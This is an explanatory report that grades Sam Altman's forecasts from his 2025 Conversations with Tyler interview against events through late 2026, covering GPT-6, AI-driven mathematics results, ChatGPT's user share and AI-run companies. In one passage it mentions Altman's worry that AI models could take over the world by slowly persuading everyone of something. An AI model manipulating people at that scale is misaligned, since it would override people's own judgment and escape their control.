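# Sam Altman's forecasts on Conversations with Tyler (2025) and how they have fared

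## What did Altman predict in the interview, and how firmly?

Sam Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019, apart from a brief dismissal in 2023. Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and the host of Conversations with Tyler, an interview podcast from the university's Mercatus Center. Cowen interviewed Altman on stage in Berkeley, California, on 17 October 2025. The episode came out on 5 November, and its transcript, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), contains more than a dozen forecasts. They range from the next OpenAI model to the price of food, and a few have dates.

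Altman gave the interview at the Progress Conference, an invitation-only event that the Roots of Progress Institute scheduled for 16 to 19 October at the Lighthaven campus (*Announcing Progress Conference 2025*, 2025). More than 350 people attended, including founders, investors, academics and policy makers, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's (2025) account of the event. They were a friendly audience for Altman's large claims. Ruy Teixeira, a political writer who attended, noticed "a fierce and generalized techno-optimism" in the crowd.

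Altman had been on the show once before. Cowen recorded that episode, *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), on 28 January 2019, when Altman still ran the startup investor Y Combinator but already spent most of his time on OpenAI. Altman made enormous forecasts about AI without dating them. He said AI would generate more sustainable economic growth than all earlier technology combined, and that people would build something "smarter than humans in every way". He also discussed, as a hypothetical, what might follow "if AI really does disemploy 80 percent of the world". He mentioned his view of "the timeline to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) without saying what it was. His one dated forecast was that there would be a fusion reactor producing more electricity than it takes in within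 the next decade, so by January 2029.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Checking a forecast requires a claim, a date and some idea of how confident the forecaster was. Two of Altman's answers in 2025, both about GPT-6, show why these matter. GPT-6 was the model generation due to follow GPT-5, which was current at the time.

Cowen asked whether scientific laboratories might get GPT-6 that year, and Altman answered, "Not this year." He did not hedge. The prediction would have been wrong if even one laboratory had GPT-6 by 31 December 2025.

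Altman's other answer was about what GPT-6 would do. He said that GPT-5 gave the first "tiny glimmers" of AI doing new science, and that "there is a chance" GPT-6 would bring a leap in science like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in humanlike conversation. Because he said only that there was a chance, no single outcome can prove the forecast wrong.

Altman said "a chance" with no adjective to indicate how likely, and forecasting researchers have long known that people disagree about what even more specific phrases mean. In *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (The Wall Street Journal, 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent took that to mean odds of about 65%, but his colleagues' answers ranged from 20% to 80%. *Vague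 verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop where people's interpretations of "fair chance" ranged from 15% to 75%.

Altman's score on this forecast depends on what probability the reader takes "there is a chance" to mean. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If GPT-6 does bring the leap, a reader who took the phrase to mean 20% would give Altman (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, a bad score, while one who took it to mean 80% would give him 0.04, an excellent one.

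By comparison, *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by Aidan McLau that gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, and the entry is graded "False". That is slightly harsh, since McLau had left a 40% chance of this outcome. Tetlock and Gardner object to a journalist doing the same thing, calling a 75% forecast "wrong" because the less likely result happened. Readers can still calculate a score for McLau's forecast (0.36), but not for Altman's.

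Four verdicts cover the state of a forecast in December 2026:

- came true: what he described happened, and by the date if there was one;
- failed: the date passed and it had not happened;
- not yet due: the date is still ahead;
- too vague to score: the date, the test or the confidence is so loose that two people who agree on the facts could disagree on the verdict.

An undated forecast can come true but can never fail, which favors the forecaster. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this problem by closing with about ten falsifiable predictions for the following twelve months. So far, those predictions have produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Altman was answering questions in front of an audience rather than writing predictions to be graded, so this report uses the fourth label more often.

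### The forecasts

*My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, Cowen's blog post announcing the episode, excerpts the exchanges about GPT-6, science and AI-run divisions. Altman also made predictions about other topics in the interview.

| Subject | Altman's words | Date stated or implied | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 in laboratories | "Not this year" | End of 2025 | Flat |
| GPT-6 and science | "There is a chance"; GPT-6 "can really do it" | GPT-6's release | Weak: a possibility only |
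| Tacit knowledge, such as how another country does business | "I don't think GPT-6 will have those intangibles" | GPT-6's release | Fairly firm: the opposite would be "very unexpected" |
| Poetry | "a real poet's okay poem", and later "we will reach the 10" | None; he declined to say whether GPT-6 or GPT-7 | Fairly firm: "I think we will" |
| A division of OpenAI run mostly by AI | "Some small single-digit number of years" | About 2027 to 2029, if "small" means two to four | Fairly firm: "not very far" |
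| An AI that runs OpenAI better than he does | "clearly will happen someday" | None | Very firm |
| Billion-dollar companies of two or three people | "I agree on all of those counts" | About April 2028, from Cowen | Agreement, with a reservation about people |
| Share of people using ChatGPT in a week | "maybe 30%" | October 2026 | Hedged: "I suspect", "maybe" |
| Profit margins | "dramatically down on most goods and services" | None | Firm |
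| Food prices | "I would bet down" | October 2035 | A bet; he would be "very disappointed" otherwise |
| Healthcare costs | "I would bet we spend less on healthcare" | None | A bet, later softened to "down a bit" |
| Housing costs | AI has no "direct attack" on the problem | "anytime soon" | Fairly firm, with an exception |
| Value of a degree from a good state university | Falls at "a slightly higher rate than the last decade" | 2030 to 2035, from Cowen | "I would guess" |
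| Energy for computing | Natural gas first, then "fusion and by solar" | "Short-term" and "long-term" | Flat on gas, "I believe" on the rest |
| Superintelligence | "There will come a moment where the superintelligence is built" | None | Flat |

Superintelligence, in the last row, means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

Altman tended to word his predictions most firmly when he gave no date. He said an AI that could do his job will "clearly" exist someday. When he named a year or a number, he usually hedged, as with the "maybe" before the 30%. The main exception is "Not this year," which he said without a hedge.

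Some forecasts in the table are less precise than they look. On healthcare, Altman moved between predicting lower spending and predicting lower prices, but spending can rise as prices fall, since a country with cheap new treatments may buy many more of them. On housing, he allowed for "very strange second-order effects" that would make homes much cheaper after all, so a large fall in prices wouldn't clearly prove him wrong. The poetry forecast depends on Cowen's own taste. Altman predicted that AI would one day write a poem worth 10 out of 10 and that Cowen would not care, because people care who wrote a poem. Cowen promised that he would care.

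### Cowen's dates and Altman's

Several of the dates came from Cowen, the interviewer. He said that billion-dollar companies with two or three people and their AIs would arrive in "two and a half years". He used to think one year, and had become more pessimistic about the humans, not about the AI. Altman agreed "on all of those counts", then said that AI could do it sooner and that society might take "much longer" to get comfortable with the idea. He accepted Cowen's date but hardly committed to it, because if no such company exists by April 2028, he can attribute the delay to people's discomfort.

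Cowen guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model able to match the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate. Altman described a similar standard but left out the year, so the one-year forecast is Cowen's alone. Cowen's questions also supplied the window of five to ten years for the value of a degree and the figure of 85% for how much of an OpenAI division AI would run. The two men disagreed outright about healthcare, on which Cowen expected people to spend a lot more.

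That leaves three timeframes that Altman volunteered: a year for ChatGPT's share of the world, a decade for food prices, and a "small single-digit number of years" for a division run mostly by AI.

Altman gave neither a rate of economic growth nor a date for superintelligence, and Cowen, an economist, asked for neither. Altman alluded to the "magnitude" of the economic impact he expected. He came closest to a growth forecast when he asked how anyone is supposed to think about the economic effects of "vastly superhuman intelligence". He has offered dates for superintelligence on other occasions, but here it came up only as the premise of a puzzle in which the system is ready and tested, and someone must decide what to type into it first. He said he meant this "spiritually, not literally".

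In *On Sam Altman's Second Conversation with Tyler Cowen*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that both men had tacitly agreed to leave out existential risk and the likely transformation of the world. This is fair about the tone but goes too far on the content. Altman did say that the social contract might have to "change significantly", and he spent some time on the worry that AI models could accidentally take over the world by slowly persuading everyone of something, though he gave no numbers.

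### A forecaster with inside knowledge and a stake

In the 2019 episode, Cowen mentioned a newspaper report that someone had cured cancer. Altman replied that it is dangerous to trust what smart people say, "especially when they have an incentive to hawk their own book". The warning also applies to chief executives, and to Altman for more than one reason.

OpenAI's staff work with models long before the public sees them. At one point in the interview, Altman confirmed that the company was preparing a test for something close to tacit knowledge, then stopped because he did not want to "pre-announce it". This inside knowledge should make his short-range forecasts better than an outsider's, but it also makes some of them less impressive. When he said "Not this year" with eleven weeks of 2025 left, he was closer to reporting a schedule than making a prediction.

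Altman also has some control over the outcomes he forecasts. OpenAI decides when to release a model and which model to call GPT-6. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company had earlier slowed the release to add safety testing, after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach its "critical" threshold. When Altman told Cowen that he expected OpenAI to try advertising "at some point", he was stating an intention he could carry out. The same is true of his answer in September 2026 on whether OpenAI would sell shares to the public, which Ma (2026) quoted in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* as "I would say not 2026". Even his forecast about a division run mostly by AI is partly under his control, since he could order the reorganisation. He doesn't control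 food prices or fusion physics, so his forecasts about them are a fairer test of his judgment.

In the autumn of 2025, the same season as the interview, Altman called a stock market listing the "most likely path" for OpenAI because it needed so much capital, according to Fortune (2026), which put the company's value at $852 billion the following June. A company in that position gains when investors, customers and recruits expect a great deal of AI. Altman's personal stake in OpenAI is much smaller than people tend to assume. He holds no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old Y Combinator investment, according to an interview reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026), in which he called turning down the stock a mistake.

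Altman has a financial interest in his fusion forecast. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him that May about possible conflicts of interest, citing press reports that he had put $375 million of his own money into the fusion company Helion in 2021. The same reports said he later proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised its value more than sixfold. His own investment would do very well if fusion and solar dominated in the long run, as he told the Berkeley audience they would. Neither man mentioned Helion on stage. Altman's stake doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence.

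Forecasters without such a stake have been much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) showed that the vast majority of their forecasts fell far short of AI laboratory heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the institute's survey of April and May 2026, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. To count as AGI, AI had to beat all but the top tenth of professionals in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

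The panel is independent, but it has not been quick to anticipate AI progress. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer.

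## What did he expect of GPT-6, above all in science, and what happened?

Altman thought GPT-6 might do for science what GPT-4 had done for conversation. He said that GPT-3, from 2020, gave a first glimmer of AI passing a "spiritual Turing test", and that GPT-4, from 2023, made the leap. In the original test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. By a "spiritual" version, Altman presumably meant that talking to the AI felt like talking to a person. He thought GPT-5 was at the same early stage in science as GPT-3 had been in conversation. Users were posting that it had worked something out, or had been "a useful collaborator on this paper".

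The analogy is about ability, and a leap in ability doesn't have to change much else. OpenAI said in November 2025 that the Turing test had gone "whooshing by" while daily life carried on.

Cowen asked what the head of a science laboratory should do on the first morning with GPT-6. Altman advised typing in the research questions the laboratory was struggling with. He said the model might offer an idea or propose an experiment, which the laboratory would still have to run.

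In the month of the interview, OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers overstated GPT-5's achievements in mathematics, and Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, deleted a post about them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

### Two written forecasts from 2025

In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), an unsigned post published the day after the podcast episode, was more cautious. OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that there would be systems capable of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond.

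The June forecast came closer. It had the right year and the word "likely", though even a minor new lemma could count as one of its "novel insights". The November post badly underestimated AI's progress in 2026, when AI settled several famous open problems. Early discoveries don't strictly make the post's second half wrong, since OpenAI was naming a date by which it felt confident. But anyone who had planned around that date would have expected the discoveries about two years too late.

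Altman's answer to Cowen described the size of the change better than either post did, but he committed to less. His answer is also compatible with the November post, since a company can expect small discoveries and still think there is a chance of large ones.

### The mathematics of 2026

The first sign of a change came in February, when OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. Feedback from experts suggested that at least five of the model's proofs were correct, but the experts found fault with one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

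On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair is shared by two points.

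Rescaling a grid can produce more pairs of points at distance 1. Two grid points that are *a* steps apart horizontally and *b* steps apart vertically lie √(*a*² + *b*²) apart, and some numbers are the sum of two squares in more than one way. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid is shrunk until the distance √65 becomes 1, each point away from the edges has 16 neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 8*n* pairs. Larger grids can use numbers with even more such sums. Erdős's construction reaches n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

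The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows about 3 × 10²¹-fold, but a fixed extra exponent eventually exceeds one that shrinks to zero, so the conjecture is false. The old grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used advanced algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

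Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. The original paper has no human co-authors, as the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) pointed out, although an OpenAI researcher ran the model. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more restrained, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools where nobody expected them to work. Most human mathematics is like that too, and the proof is well beyond a "very small" discovery.

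At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of Astra, the model OpenAI released a month later as GPT-6. One was the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answered a central question in group theory, roughly whether simpler finite structures can approximate every group. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

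Several mathematicians objected to how OpenAI presented the results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, which OpenAI had not credited. Colleagues of the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio traced the key step of the non-sofic result to papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later corrected the wording. These objections don't make the theorems wrong, but they do mean that Astra contributed less to those two results than OpenAI first suggested.

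OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations, so Altman's 2025 forecast of "Not this year" was correct. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra also helped with a new result on prime numbers, which shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other. The previous bound was 240.

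On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those it tried. Another 27% were special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, and computing cost roughly $100 to $1,000 per problem on average. OpenAI said almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

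Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in the "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems.

OpenAI's models also worked on the old problem of how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for tables with *n* rows and columns. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, but OpenAI's answer is 9/4, or 2.25 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI published the faster method on 2 October, and several human researchers have since proved it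 in their own ways; one account is Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released its own proof that no method can beat 9/4, and said that it had formalised the result in Lean. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the size of a very large table multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method.

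On 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing "exotic" spheres. These spaces match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

### Was the forecast about GPT-6 or about 2026?

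GPT-6 produced only some of these results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that October's papers came from a model that OpenAI had not released. In September, according to The Next Web, the company announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and credited it to an internal model "more capable than GPT-6 Astra". About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours.

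The most famous result of the year came from Anthropic, not OpenAI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated GPT-6, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

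| Date in 2026 | Result | System | GPT-6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Unreleased OpenAI model | Not identified as GPT-6 |
| Start of August | Ten results, including non-sofic groups | Internal version of Astra | Yes, before release |
| 3 September | Closer pairs of primes | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | No |
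| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude | No |
| 23 November | Minimum spanning tree algorithm | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, an update |
| 24 November | Proof that the matrix exponent is 9/4 | OpenAI model | Not identified as GPT-6 |
| 4 December | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Not identified as GPT-6 |

Altman's "GPT-6" makes more sense as shorthand for the next generation of models, from any company, than as the name of a single model, because mathematics would have leapt in 2026 even if OpenAI had never released a model with that name. The unit distance disproof came more than three months before GPT-6's release, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google were reporting advances too. On this reading, the possibility Altman described came true for mathematics, though he had called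 it only a chance. If he strictly meant a single model, the August results are still enough to say that GPT-6 made the leap in mathematics.

### Sciences that need experiments

Altman said "science", and mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof contains everything needed to check it, and a computer can often do the checking. A chemist with a promising idea has to make the compound, and a medical researcher has to wait to see whether patients get better.

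OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-6 improved much less in biology and chemistry. The company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro (genomics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
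| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The big gains are in work that a model can complete entirely on a computer. On LifeSciBench, Astra's score barely differs from GPT-5.6's. This comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because he forecast a leap from GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 already included part of that improvement. Even so, the changes in the last three rows don't resemble the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

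AI was already being used in laboratory experiments before GPT-6. A paper from February 2026, listed by There's An AI For That, describes a laboratory in which GPT-5 directed experiments to make proteins more cheaply outside living cells. OpenAI and Molecule.one later used GPT-5.4 in a nearly autonomous "AI chemist" that improved an important reaction for making drugs. Both are useful optimisations, closer to the glimmers Altman described than to the leap. GPT-6 had been out for only three months by early December, which is very little time to design, run and publish a laboratory study, let alone test a drug on people.

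Many scientists find that AI gives them ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The survey came out in the same month as GPT-6, so it mostly describes earlier models, but a better model could easily make the backlog longer. A laboratory head who follows Altman's advice and types in a dozen research questions may get back a dozen good experiments, but would have the same staff and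 equipment to run them.

AI research is an exception among the experimental sciences because its experiments run on computers. OpenAI says it met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026.

The mathematics has yet to help the other sciences much. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected that people who understood all the new ideas would eventually find some. So as of December 2026, the leap covers mathematics, theoretical computer science and a good deal of the scientific work done on computers, while the evidence in biology, chemistry and medicine still looks like glimmers.

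### Local knowledge and poetry

Altman made one forecast about what GPT-6 would not be able to do. Cowen brought up OpenAI's talks with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and asked whether its managers would learn to do business there by reading 25 books, asking GPT-6 or calling in three experts. Altman said they would bring in experts, and that he would be surprised if GPT-6 made this unnecessary.

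The closest evidence is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026), for which Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

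The test supports Altman's doubts, because part of what the models lacked was judgment that people pick up on the job and rarely write down. But knowing what a good Epoch report looks like is different from knowing how to negotiate in Riyadh, and general weaknesses in research could also explain the low scores. Altman was probably right about GPT-6. The evaluation he declined to announce early on stage would be more direct evidence.

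Altman expected a model, perhaps GPT-6 or GPT-7, to write what Cowen would accept as "a real poet's okay poem". Cowen thought AI poetry would get to 8.8 out of 10 within a few years but might never reach 10. He worried that developers often grade a model's output in training against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and that a great poem may be great in a way no rubric anticipates. Altman replied that people who cannot write a 10 can still recognise one, and that their judgments might be enough to train a model. He compared poets to chess players, who know that computers play far better than they do but still care mainly about beating their human opponents.

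Cowen guessed that AI would write a poem as good as a median Neruda within a year, a deadline that passed in October 2026. Altman set no deadline for his forecast. The scores that OpenAI published with Astra include a test of reading string quartet sheet music but no test of writing poems. A fair test would mix a model's poems with lesser-known Neruda poems and hide the poets' names from the judges. If Altman is right that people care who wrote a poem, knowing the names would affect the judges' grades.

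## How did he expect AI to change companies, prices and growth, and what do the figures show?

Altman's forecast about ChatGPT is the easiest of his economic forecasts to check, because it has a number and a date. He said that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and he suspected that "maybe 30%" would a year later, which made the deadline 17 October 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, repeated the figure on 2 November, according to the investment research site Sacra. That is about 14.5% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. The forecast failed, since a 30% share would have meant about 2.5 billion users.

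| Date | Weekly users | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 800 million | About 10% |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 11% |
| End of July 2026 | About 1 billion | 12% |
| Late September to early November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 14.5% |
| Altman's forecast for October 2026 | 2.5 billion | 30% |

Altman's forecast required ChatGPT's weekly users to triple in a year, but they grew by about half. ChatGPT gained 400 million weekly users, about a quarter of the 1.7 billion it needed. The starting figure comes from OpenAI (2025), which announced it eleven days before the interview, and the February figure comes from CTV News.

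Altman may have extrapolated from OpenAI's own plans. The company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). If ChatGPT had grown from 800 million to a billion users in the last twelve weeks of 2025 and kept growing at the same percentage rate until October 2026, it would have reached about 2 billion, or 25% of the world's population. Instead, it was still approaching a billion in late July 2026. OpenAI had faced increased competition, according to CTV News. Altman's forecast was far off even though he could see usage figures that nobody outside OpenAI had. If ChatGPT keeps growing by half each year, it will reach 2.5 billion users in the summer of 2028.

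The true share is probably a little below 14.5%. According to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI counted each login as a user and used browser cookies to identify people who had not logged in. Someone with separate work and home accounts was counted twice. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents, but any double counting means Altman's forecast missed by more than the 14.5% figure implies.

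Altman's forecast would fare better if it covered every chatbot, but he named ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while that of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). However, many people use both.

He also said that people find "more and more sophisticated things" to do with ChatGPT once they start. The number of paying users gives this some support. In February OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By December more than 100 million people were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item based on Bloomberg's reporting. Paying users grew about twice as fast as users overall, but they are still only about one in twelve.

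### Companies run by AI

Altman told Cowen it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He meant an AI running "the whole thing", not just parts of the company such as the finance department, as Cowen had assumed. He finds it a useful thought experiment to ask what would have to happen before an AI could run OpenAI much better than he does, and what stands in the way.

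Cowen objected that the public side of a chief executive's job is becoming more important. Altman offered to keep that part for himself and let the AI make the decisions. This makes the forecast more plausible but harder to check, because outsiders won't know whether he follows the AI's decisions or just asks for its opinion. The forecast also can't fail, because Altman said only that this would happen "someday". Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, requires every company director to be human, so an AI chief executive would answer to a human board that could dismiss it.

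Cowen asked Altman when AI would run 85% of one division of OpenAI, and ruled out "a tiny, insignificant division". Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years". He seems to plan around a similar period, since he told Cowen he likes to hire people who are thinking seriously about what their working day will look like in three years.

Nobody said what the 85% measures. Suppose a finance department handles 10,000 expense claims a month, and AI settles 9,900 of them while people decide the other 100, set the budget and negotiate with the banks. AI makes 99% of the decisions by number, but few people would say it runs the department.

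OpenAI now sells a tool for this narrow kind of delegation called Decisions, which it introduced at its developer conference in September 2026. A company gives the AI a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, and the AI chooses among them. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, describes it as meant for companies that want AI judgment "without giving it unlimited freedom". OpenAI also launched Dots, an assistant that keeps working on assigned projects in the background. These products help with the routine part of running a division. The judgment is harder, and Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for staff on any task suggests that AI was not ready for it in November 2026. The forecast is not yet due, and the most likely first case is OpenAI's research organisation, where agents already do part of the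 work.

Altman also thought someone could soon replace email, documents and the messaging program Slack with a system in which people's AI agents "work most stuff out" among themselves and bring only the difficult matters to their owners. He said OpenAI was "very far" from having this internally because it hadn't tried. Eleven months later the company launched ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace for teams and their agents, which Scribner compares to a combination of Slack, Notion and Google Drive. Altman was right that such a product was within reach, but it is unclear whether the agents settle most things without people.

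Cowen predicted that there would be billion-dollar companies run by two or three people by April 2028, and Altman accepted the forecast. By early 2024, Altman was already telling people that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year of the first one-person billion-dollar company. Instagram came fairly close in 2012, long before chatbots could write software, with 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion.

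Press reports in 2026 suggested the telehealth company Medvi as a candidate, but others soon raised doubts. Any such claim depends on what "billion-dollar" means, because a company can have a billion dollars in sales and be worth much less, especially if most of that money goes to advertising and supplies. It also depends on who counts as running the company. A telehealth business needs licensed doctors and pharmacies, and if it hires other firms to provide them, hundreds of people may do the work while only two or three are on its payroll. A software company run by its two founders alone would be a clearer example.

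Altman thought a lack of trust might hold such companies back. He gave the example of patients who want a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better, and allowed that this preference might be irrational. But some caution is rational. A company that gives an AI control of its bank accounts has reason to worry about security. In the week of the September conference, OpenAI itself decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of similar concerns.

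### Food, healthcare, housing and margins

Altman published his most extreme vision of falling prices in a March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, something that cost $100 would cost about $3 after ten years. He reasoned that labour accounts for much of the cost of most things, and that AI would make labour very cheap.

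He was much more moderate with Cowen, predicting only that food would get cheaper within a decade. American food prices rose by more than a fifth between the essay and the interview.

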